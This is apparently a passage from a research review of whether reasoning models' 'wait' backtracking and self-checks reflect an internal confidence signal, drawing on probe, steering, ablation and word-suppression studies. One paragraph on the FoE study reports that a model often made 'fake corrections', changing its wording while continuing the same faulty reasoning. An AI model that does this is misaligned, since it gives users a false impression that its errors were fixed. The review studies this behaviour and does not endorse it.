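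The gap between these results is smaller than it looks. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to catching about 32% of backtracks at the same false-alarm rate, and catching 47% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87. The activations therefore seem to add something, but surface features alone predict backtracking fairly well. Because backtracks are rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. If 5% of chunks backtrack, only about a third of the flagged chunks would do so.

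The paper concludes that backtracking reflects "a structured internal regime" and not only superficial linguistic cues. The comparison reasonably supports this, but an internal regime needn't involve uncertainty. A model about to write "wait" out of habit must also have activations that make the word likely, and a good probe would detect them. To support premise 3, the probe would have to predict backtracking from features that also predict error.

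### Many traces of the same problem

Comparing several traces of the same problem largely controls for difficulty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. At each of 20 training checkpoints, they sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures. Together with traces from larger models tested on mathematics, these made up the million traces in which they found a shift of reasoning only about 6.31% of the time.

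In the small model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%. Most of this gap comes from the Rush Hour puzzles. The model solved almost none of them and shifted far more often on them than elsewhere, so the gap is not strong evidence that shifts lower accuracy.

| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
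| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

About 83% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour. Pooling the three tasks would give about 5% accuracy with a shift and 16% without, even if shifts were unrelated to accuracy within each task. The result for mathematics is more informative. Comparing traces of the same problem, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro estimate that those with a shift were about 8 percentage points less likely to be right. On crosswords, the same comparison found traces with a shift slightly more likely to be right, but the difference was not reliable.

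Lower accuracy after a shift isn't evidence against the uncertainty explanation. A model that changes course when an attempt is going badly will tend to do so in attempts that end badly, just as people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't.

If shifts follow the model's uncertainty, they should be more common in traces with high entropy, giving an odds ratio above 1. To test this directly, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro again compared traces of the same problem. When a trace's average entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift were 0.77 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02, p = 0.07). This figure also combines tasks that behaved differently. The ratio was 2.05 for crosswords, 1.19 for Rush Hour and 0.58 for mathematics. For the larger models on mathematics, it was 0.63 and 0.67 at two temperatures, with no clear link at the other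 two.

The researchers suggest that in mathematics, high entropy often goes with diffuse wandering rather than a definite change of plan. Their measure, the average entropy over a whole trace, may also be too coarse. If a 600-word trace has an entropy of 0.3 except in the 30 words before a "wait", where it rises to 1.0, the average is still only 0.335. Uncertainty lasting a sentence or two could therefore prompt every shift and barely change the average. The average also includes everything the model wrote after the shift.

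It's also questionable how far these results apply to reasoning models. The main model is very small, and the mathematics prompt limited solutions to 750 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning with several changes of course. When the researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 in the same format, only 54% of its mathematics traces without a shift reached the right answer. Yan and colleagues' distilled 8-billion-parameter model solved 86% of the same benchmark when it had thousands of tokens, so the format probably prevented DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning as it normally does. DeepSeek-R1's rate of shifts is also uncertain, because the paper gives 0% to 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in its tables.

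### Making a model reconsider

Useful changes of course were rare in these models, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether prompting a model to reconsider would help. They ran the small model a second time on each problem with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics but hardly changed on crosswords and Rush Hour. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters also rose, but that of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 44.2% to 40.0%.

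All these figures compare the second pass with the first. The paper doesn't report results for a second pass without the cue, which would be the obvious control. An independent second attempt would on average score the same as the first, so luck alone can't explain the gain. But if the model could build on its first attempt, the extra reasoning might have helped even without the "wait".

The counts of changed answers show that the reconsideration was unselective. In mathematics, the small model changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Both figures were about 23% of the answers of that kind, so accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama changed 37% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22% of its wrong ones.

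The researchers also report that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. In the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the rest. However, the high-entropy traces started at only 19.7% accuracy, and some of their improvement would come with any second attempt, because an unusually bad trace tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. When the researchers held the problem and the first answer's correctness fixed, entropy no longer predicted accuracy on the second pass (odds ratio of 1.02). A smaller follow-up at the end of training, using three different cues, did find a strong link (odds ratios of 2.2 to 2.5).

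The model didn't choose when to reconsider, so the experiment doesn't show what makes a model reconsider unprompted. The experiment is more relevant to premise 4, which requires that reconsidering helps, and that it helps more when the model is uncertain. Reconsidering helped both Qwen models but not Llama, and the evidence is mixed on whether it helps more when the model is uncertain.

### Why the results differ

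| Study | What it counts | Measure of uncertainty | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boppana and colleagues | Paragraphs with a turn | Probed probability of the final choice | Different questions | About twice as many turns in unsettled traces |
| Boppana and colleagues | Turns near a shift | Change in that probability | Moments in a trace | Inconsistent |
| Hwang and colleagues | "Wait" | Probability of the correct answer | Moments in a trace | "Wait" both before and after the jump |
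| Yan and colleagues | Paragraphs with a keyword | Entropy over words in the previous paragraph | Moments, across all questions | Modestly higher before reflection |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Traces with a change of course | Entropy over words, averaged over the trace | Traces of the same problem | Opposite signs on different tasks |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Yan and colleagues searched for keywords and found that a reflection followed about a third of all paragraphs, whereas Boppana and colleagues used a judge and found a turn in 4% to 9%. Many of the reflections identified by keyword must be checks that change nothing. Uncertainty could prompt such checks without prompting the change of plan that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's judge required.

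The studies also measure different kinds of uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues' probe tracks uncertainty about the answer, while the two entropy studies measure uncertainty about the next word. The studies examine stretches of reasoning from one paragraph to a whole trace, in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

The best-supported finding is that models backtrack more on questions where they are less certain. Boppana and colleagues found this in two large models, and it is consistent with the higher rates of "wait" in traces that end in wrong answers. There is weaker evidence that models backtrack at the moments when they are unsure. It consists mainly of Yan and colleagues' entropy result, from one distilled model on easy arithmetic, and the timing result for DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, which didn't hold for science questions.

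This is awkward for premise 3, because difficulty cues alone would produce the better-supported link. Yan and colleagues measured uncertainty just before the reflection but pooled their questions, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro kept the problem fixed but averaged entropy over the whole trace. So neither study shows whether a model is more likely to write "wait" after a line it was uncertain about than after one it was confident in on another attempt at the same problem.

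## Changing the internal signal: steering and removal experiments

If a confidence signal makes a model backtrack, changing the signal without changing the text should change how often the model backtracks. Steering can test this because it alters the activations directly. A steering experiment has already provided evidence that confidence affects whether a model declines to answer a question, but the models in it gave short answers without long reasoning.

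Cheng and colleagues steered three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Two, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, had gone through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had produced the third by distillation. The researchers intervened at the points where a model has proposed an answer and can stop or continue. The models usually continue but rarely reach a new answer.

### A direction built from stated confidence

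The direction comes from the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 9, in a sentence appended after each proposal. If the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, its stated confidence is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. With M⁺ for a sample of proposals above the median and M⁻ for a sample below it, the direction is

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

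Here h(p) is the model's list of activations at the last token of the appended sentence. If each list held only two numbers, and the lists averaged (5, 2) in the high group and (3, 2) in the low group, the direction would be (2, 0).

To steer the model, the researchers leave out the appended sentence and add the direction at the last token of the proposal, just before the model would write "wait" or stop. A positive strength pushes towards confidence and a negative one towards doubt. At strength 1, the added vector is as long as the average activation at that point in the network, which is a large change.

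The direction is fairly stable. Cheng and colleagues built a direction from each of five question sets, and within each model any two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The proposals ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers asked for confidence from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high". In Olmo 3, one end of the direction promotes words such as "flawless" and the other promotes words such as "questionable".

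### What the confidence direction changes

For comparison, the researchers built a stopping direction by subtracting the average activations at earlier proposals from those at final ones. They applied both directions to 500 proposals per model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability that the next word is an interruption such as "wait" or "but", and the change in stated confidence on the 0-to-9 scale.

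| Model | Direction | Interruption, negative steering | Interruption, positive steering | Confidence, negative steering | Confidence, positive steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36 | −22 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Stopping | +26 | −30 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +42 | −22 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Stopping | +40 | −24 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Distilled | Confidence | +40 | −34 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
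| Distilled | Stopping | +43 | −38 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The confidence direction is built without reference to "wait", yet it changes the probability of an interruption about as much as a direction built from stopping behaviour. This is good evidence that the two behaviours share some internal mechanisms. These figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because each comes from the best of five directions. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction built from graduate-level science questions had only about 40% of the effect of the best one, which was built from competition mathematics.

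The reverse transfer is weak, with the stopping direction changing stated confidence by less than one point on average. Its upward effect seems comparable to that of the confidence direction only because the scale ends at 9. When the model's initial confidence was low enough to leave room for an increase, the confidence direction often added more than two points and the stopping direction less than one.

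We would expect this asymmetry if confidence comes before the decision to stop in the causal chain, because changing confidence would then affect stopping but not the reverse. It could also arise because the stopping direction in Olmo 3 mostly makes particular words more or less likely, including "However", "But" and the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. We wouldn't expect such a direction to change a confidence rating, whatever makes the model stop. The asymmetry therefore shows that the confidence direction does more than control whether the model writes "wait", but it is weaker evidence about whether confidence comes before the decision to stop.

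Models also tend to state higher confidence later in a trace, so the direction might encode position. To check this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. The new direction kept 89% of the effect on interruptions, so position explains little of that effect.

Steering at one token could change the next word without changing the reasoning that follows, so the researchers also let the models continue from a proposal while steering every new token. From proposals in the middle of a trace, steering towards confidence led to 4.18 fewer later proposals and 1,323 fewer tokens on average, while steering towards doubt led to 4.75 more proposals and 2,511 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest loss was 1.2 percentage points. These results use strengths between 0.1 and 0.75, chosen for each model. At strength −0.5, Qwen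 3 wrote 14,000 more tokens on average and lost 41 points of accuracy, which suggests that strong steering can stop a model from working properly.

One of their examples is a problem about a woman who spends $155 on lunch. Without steering, the distilled model answers $155, expresses confidence in that answer and stops. When they steer it towards doubt, it gives the same answer, then rereads the problem and writes "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

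Steering towards confidence mostly makes a model keep the answer it has. Cheng and colleagues had Olmo 3 continue from wrong proposals on problems it had solved in at least one trace. It recovered in 16% of unsteered continuations and 11% of those steered towards confidence. When it continued from right proposals on problems it sometimes got wrong, it ended up wrong in 7% of unsteered continuations and 4% of those steered towards confidence. These figures come from only 65 and 68 proposals, but the small loss from fewer recoveries and the small gain from fewer new errors would explain why accuracy barely moved.

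They also steered whole traces from the first token, at strength 0.1. This shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but Olmo 3's accuracy on competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The researchers suggest that early confidence suppresses backtracking at steps where it would help, but the drop could be due to chance because there were only 30 problems. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, but traces were shortened much less.

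### Confident words and confident activations

A hedge in the text can make a model re-check its work, so Cheng and colleagues compared steering with rewriting the text. Where the model had interrupted a proposal, they either replaced the sentence with a more confident one, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 393", or added such a sentence after it.

Replacing the sentence changed the probability of another interruption by at most 6 percentage points. Steering at strength 1 lowered it by 48 to 71 points. Adding a confident sentence lowered it by only 3 to 31 points, but made the models end their reasoning within 128 tokens more often than steering did. A neutral sentence that repeated the answer also made the models stop sooner, so part of the effect must come from repetition, perhaps because models often state the answer twice just before they finish reasoning.

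At final proposals, rewording had a much bigger effect. Replacing the sentence with a hedged one, such as "Perhaps the answer is 393", raised the probability of an interruption by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. Steering towards doubt at strength 0.5 raised it slightly less.

So the models respond to difficulty cues in the text. This is compatible with a confidence signal, because reading "perhaps" may lower that signal, which then makes "wait" more likely. One could test this by inserting the hedge while holding the activations along the confidence direction at their previous level. If the hedge still triggered "wait", it would have to do so through some other mechanism.

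### The same direction without steering

Cheng and colleagues also ran the model without steering and measured how far its activations lay along the confidence direction at each proposal. They correlated this with whether the model then stopped.

| Model | Correlation with stopping | Correlation with probability of an interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | 0.49 | −0.68 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.64 | −0.60 |
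| Distilled | 0.00 | −0.46 |

The highest possible correlation with stopping was 0.87. In the two models trained by reinforcement learning, the direction correlated with stopping more strongly than stated confidence did (0.33 and 0.26). This was also true in traces that ended in a wrong answer, where stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with stopping. Perhaps a model's internal confidence affects when it stops even if its stated confidence does not.

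Unlike the steering results, these correlations could be confounded. Stopping always follows the last proposal in a trace, so anything that increases along the trace will correlate with stopping. The proposals also come from many problems, so problem difficulty could contribute to the link with interruptions.

The distilled model's two results are compatible. In this model, about 38% of the proposals before the last aren't followed by an interrupting word, so a quantity can predict interruptions without predicting stopping. Cheng and colleagues propose tracking the direction through training to see whether reinforcement learning strengthens its link to stopping. This would be relevant to premise 4, since a distilled model learns where to stop by imitation. But one distilled model is weak evidence that it does, especially as its direction came from grade-school arithmetic and the other two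 models' directions came from competition mathematics.

Entropy, measured as the average uncertainty over words in a proposal, had no significant relationship with whether the proposal was the final one. This doesn't count against a confidence signal, because a model can be nearly certain how to word an answer that it has reason to doubt.

The researchers also noticed that models occasionally end a trace without any sign of confidence, with a remark like "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X". High confidence may therefore be sufficient but not necessary to make a model stop. The remark could reflect an internal signal that further work won't help, or it could be a stock ending that the model learned.

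### What the base model already contains

Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated where the mechanism for backtracking comes from (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025). They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. A judge model marked the backtracks in 300 of the reasoning model's traces. The researchers then averaged activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over all the traces.

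They derived the direction twice from the same traces, once using the reasoning model's activations and once using those of the base model as it processed the text. The two directions were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74), and either one made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that precedes backtracking, and distillation seems to have connected that representation to the behaviour.

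It is unclear what the base model's direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it must work through later layers. In the unsteered model, Ward and colleagues found it active in many places where no backtracking followed, and inactive in some places where backtracking did follow. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

They also found that adding random noise to the activations made the model write "wait" more often, although the increase was smaller than with their direction. A model may well reconsider when its processing is disrupted, so a rise in "wait" under steering is weak evidence about what the direction represents. Cheng and colleagues' result is less open to this doubt, because steering the opposite way made interruptions rarer, and disruption alone is unlikely to do that.

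Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same distilled model without choosing a direction in advance. They trained a network to break down the activations of the base and reasoning models into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero just before "wait" would change the word's probability. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

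The features that promote "wait" mostly activate on words like "wait" and "but", and adding them often produced strings such as "WaitWait...". On average, adding them didn't make the first "wait" appear earlier, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly. Many of these features may only represent the word itself.

The features that suppress "wait" were more varied. Adding one of them could make the model conclude, return to an earlier approach, or repeat that it didn't know. A feature associated with expressing uncertainty made "wait" less likely, which is a little awkward for the uncertainty explanation, though a model can express doubt in other words. These observations come from a single prompt about finding three primes that add up to 100, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as results. In a follow-up on 100 mathematics problems, three suppressing features left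 accuracy close to the original 81%, and one promoting feature lowered it to 61%.

*From Emergence to Control* focuses on the last token before "wait". Its 1.5-billion-parameter base model almost never reflects unprompted. When the researchers gave it the opening of a distilled model's trace, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. They then compared activations at tokens just before "wait" with activations at identical tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The two groups separated clearly in a two-dimensional plot for both models.

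Matching the tokens rules out the simplest explanation, that the activations differ only because the words do. It doesn't rule out a habit of re-checking after every proposed answer. A model with that habit would have different activations at the full stop after "so the answer is 383" than at the full stop after "let x be the number of boxes", even though the token is the same.

The researchers used the average difference between the groups as a reflection direction v, and strengthened it by replacing the activations h with

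$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how much of the direction is already present. The formula amplifies an existing tendency and does nothing where h has no component along v. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 84.1% to 87.4%, while its solutions doubled in length. The base model Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 44.8% to 56.8%. Making that model write more by adding "wait" to its short solutions took it only to 46.0%, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

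This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that steering never made a base model backtrack, but both results could be right because longer and more accurate solutions needn't contain more backtracking. The accuracy figures also need some caution. Several unsteered models scored between 6% and 16% on four-option science questions, where guessing gives 25%, probably because many of their outputs contained no readable answer. Some of the improvement on other tests could therefore come from finishing in the expected format.

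### An evaluator that doesn't improve the answers

Removing a signal, unlike adding one, shows what the model does without it. *Backtracking is Decorative*, in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that removing the internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halves how often models backtrack, without changing their accuracy. This held across several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning.

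The paper describes the whole circuit behind a change of course in one model. The circuit consists of a sensor, an evaluator that estimates whether the current line of reasoning is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the interrupting word. The base model already has all but the gate, which reinforcement learning adds. The decision to change course therefore comes before the word "wait" and depends partly on the evaluator's estimate.

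If that description is right, it supports premises 2 and 3 in that model. A working evaluator of correctness can drive a behaviour that does not improve accuracy. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems at the first attempt. Its evaluator flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and only 14 of the 70 right ones, and the model re-checks every flagged answer. The signal is good and the model acts on it, but a re-check that repeats the original reasoning tends to repeat the original mistake. If the 38 checks correct 2 wrong answers and spoil 2 right ones, accuracy stays at 70%.

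This model would meet the first three conditions for procedural metacognition. A student who correctly senses that her answer is wrong, and rechecks it without finding the error, is still monitoring her work, even though she can't correct it. The result is a bigger problem for premise 4, because rewarding right answers can't strengthen a link between doubt and checking if checking never helps. But checking may have helped earlier in training, when the model made more errors that rechecking could catch, and an experiment on the finished model can't rule that out.

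Calling the backtracking "decorative" also overstates what the removal shows. About half of the backtracking survived, and the useful corrections could be in that half. A model that no longer writes "wait" might still make the same corrections without marking them.

Two further findings complicate the idea of a single confidence signal. First, how the sensor and evaluator combine depends on the subject matter, and the researchers' preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every domain they tested. If the sign differs between domains, the same internal reading could encourage backtracking in one and discourage it in another, which would not fit a rule that low confidence always prompts a check. Second, the gate is spread over many directions, and steering along only a few doesn't reproduce it. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless changed backtracking using one direction.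 That direction might act on the gate's inputs, or it might push the model towards "wait" by a route the gate doesn't normally use.

### What steering cannot show

That last possibility applies to every steering experiment. Telling a man there are burglars nearby will make him check his door, but this doesn't show that fear of burglars is why he checks it every night. Similarly, Ward and colleagues' direction strongly induces backtracking but doesn't reliably indicate when the model will backtrack on its own.

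The size of the intervention also matters. When Cheng and colleagues raised the steering strength from −1 to 1, the probability of an interruption changed by 59 to 74 percentage points. If unsteered activations varied only a twentieth as much along the direction, and the effect shrank in proportion, natural changes in confidence would change the probability by only 3 or 4 points, and most backtracking would have other causes. Steering may also produce activations that no text could, in which case the model's response would be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

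Three further results would strengthen the case. First, in unsteered traces of the same problem, activations along the direction should be lower just before a backtrack than at similar points without one. The probes in *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* predict backtracking in unsteered traces, but they could rely on quite different information. Second, holding activations along the direction at their average should make backtracking less responsive to errors. Third, copying the natural value from a shaky attempt into a sound attempt at the same problem should make "wait" more likely, without pushing the model to an artificial extreme.

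The direction should also predict whether the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues report correlations involving stopping and interruptions, but a direction could control how sure a model sounds and how often it re-checks while being only weakly related to its errors.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) supplies some of this evidence for one model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers built a direction in the model's activations from 300 invented conversations, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player had discovered the rule, the researchers took the next paragraph and subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it. The difference should reflect the change from not yet having succeeded to having succeeded. The researchers used neither stated confidence nor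 backtracking to build the direction.

This direction also tracks confidence in mathematics. Just before the model said whether its solution was correct, activations along the direction distinguished confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75. Steering towards high values made backtracking rarer, and steering towards low values made it more common. In unsteered traces, the activations dropped sharply just before a backtrack. This adds to the steering evidence because it shows that the signal also changes before backtracking without intervention. The drop could still be a response to the text, if the model had just written something visibly wrong.

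It is less certain that the direction represents the chance of being right. Jiang and colleagues found higher values for working code than for damaged versions of it. But shortening the variable names to single letters, which leaves a program working, lowered the value more than real bugs did. The value therefore looks more like a measure of fluency than an evaluation of correctness. They also trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the value at that word rose. When asked to use the word in naming their functions and variables, these copies wrote fewer comments and explained their code less, as the original model did when steered towards high value. The signal can therefore rise, and the model can behave more confidently, for reasons unrelated to whether its solution works.

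## Self-verification: when does a check correct anything?

An internal signal may make a model recheck its answer, but this only helps if the check can reveal an error. A model that writes "The answer is 383. Yes, 383" has only repeated its wrong answer, which can't reveal the mistake.

A check is real only if it could have failed and failure would have changed what the model did next. Restating a result is never a real check, because it can't fail. Whether repeating the same method is a real check depends on the kind of error. If the model gives the wrong answer 58 a probability of 0.50 when it works out 17 × 4, a second attempt will disagree with the first about half the time, which makes it a fair check. If it gives 58 a probability of 0.98, the second attempt will repeat the mistake 49 times out of 50. The model can also copy the wrong product from its earlier text. Splitting 17 into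 10 and 7 is safer because the model then works out 10 × 4 and 7 × 4 instead of 17 × 4.

A model can also continue with faulty reasoning after a check finds an error. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed out errors from early in the trace. While the model was on its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1% of cases and made a "fake correction" in 32.4%, editing the wording but continuing with the same faulty reasoning. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% for real corrections.

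### The re-checks in the pencil trace

Line 4 of the pencil trace is a real check because the model recomputes 17 × 4, gets a different product and changes everything that depends on it.

Line 5 adds 240 and 168 to get 408, which agrees with line 4. The sum could have disagreed, but the trace doesn't show what the model would have done then. To find out, one could change line 4 so that it still gives 398 and 383, then let the model continue from "10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168". Line 5 is a real check if the model revises 383, but not if it writes "which makes 398".

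Line 6 checks whether customers returned pencils or boxes. To test this check, one would change the question to say "boxes" and leave the trace unchanged. The right answer would then be 408 − 360 = 48, and a model that still wrote "Pencils" would not have reread the question.

Lines 5 and 6 were unnecessary, but they could still be real checks. Most studies count how often an answer changes, and by that measure a real check of a correct answer looks the same as an empty one.

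### Banning the words

If a model needs these words to check its work, it should make more mistakes when it can't write them. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving "wait", "hmm" and the other words on their list such low scores that the model almost never chose them. The table shows accuracy with and without this suppression on three sets of American school competition problems. AMC is the easiest set.

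| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16% to 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13% to 16% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a two-point change over five runs is a difference of three answers out of 150. It is safest to conclude that accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers also counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, so shorter traces could gain points by ending in time. The ban reduced accuracy more on visual problems. Kimi-VL, a small model that reasons about images, lost 7.25 points on one test while its traces shrank by 60%.

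Banning the words didn't eliminate the checks. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B under the ban discarded a false root and then substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Substitution is a better check than repeating the derivation, so in this example the ban removed mostly repetition.

Wang and colleagues found that the ban did hurt smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation. Their scores fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while those of the 32-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning, held steady. The researchers attribute the difference to the training, but the distilled models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so size could also explain it.

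Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of words in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 15.1% to 10.1%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 21.6% to 23.4%. Both models lost 2 to 3 points on grade-school arithmetic. Yu and colleagues report that the models still verified and revised their work without the banned words.

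The larger model's gain is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the same model with a higher token limit and found that it needed an average of 7,259 tokens to reach its first answer on AIME 2024. It got about 52% of the answers right. Under the shorter limit, many traces must have ended before reaching an answer, so anything that shortened them could have raised the score.

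As a control, Yu and colleagues banned randomly chosen words instead of "wait", and accuracy on AIME 2024 was even lower, at 7.3% for the small model and 20.1% for the larger one. Banning any set of words evidently disrupts a model somewhat, so a small loss after banning "wait" isn't evidence that "wait" helped.

A more selective method bans the words according to how certain the model is. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) reports that this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2024 by 28.7% without reducing accuracy. That suggests the model often writes these words when it is already fairly certain, so they probably reflect habit more than doubt.

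### What changes after the first answer

Kang and colleagues measured how often re-checking changes an answer without outside intervention. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and a program scored each candidate. Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection.

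More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure makes re-checking look worse than it is, because most first answers were already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that later reasoning corrects, minus any right answers it makes wrong. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight models gives the following.

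| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Re-checking seems to correct two in five wrong answers on Math500 and almost none on AIME 2024. Difficulty can't fully explain the difference, since re-checking corrects wrong answers less often on AMC than on Olympiad Bench, even though AMC is easier.

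Answer format may explain part of the difference. Every AIME answer is a whole number, while answers in Math500 and Olympiad Bench can be fractions or formulas, which are harder to extract correctly. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of the extracted candidates in a sample. Since only 9% of first answers on Math500 counted as wrong, a few extraction errors could account for a good part of the apparent repair.

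The definition also leaves out every correction made before the first answer. If the model in the pencil trace had caught "17 × 4 = 58" at the end of line 2, its first answer would have been 393, and Kang and colleagues would have credited the first try. Their results concern re-checking finished answers and provide little evidence about backtracking in the middle of a solution.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with Qwen3 and distilled models, and their result is bleaker. They set aside the cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. In the rest, later solutions repaired a wrong first one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and spoiled a right one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time. (The second range isn't the chance that a right answer goes wrong. If 70 of 100 cases are right throughout, 13% of the other 30 is about 4 spoiled answers out of 74.)

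The two papers disagree about Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first answer, whereas *FoE* reports nearly three times as many spoiled answers as repaired ones. Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, while *FoE* appears to score the later solutions themselves, some of which the model may have later discarded.

### Errors in someone else's text

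Re-checking could fail because the model can't see the error or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He calls the gap a blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

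A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the mistake is its own rather than the user's. A drop from 60% to 21%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 models, none of them reasoning models. In his example, a model tells a user that 1 + 1 isn't 3, but when "The answer is 3" appears in its own answer, it ends its message without correcting the error.

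Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without long reasoning, recovered from only 11.7% of the errors in its own answers when run without it. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as in its reasoning mode (84.3%). The model could already correct its errors, but something had to make it continue.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. The distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better on arithmetic when the error was its own (91.6%) than when it was not (88.9%). But the 8-billion-parameter version still missed many of its own errors on trivially easy questions, scoring 46.2% on those and 90.6% on errors that were not its own.

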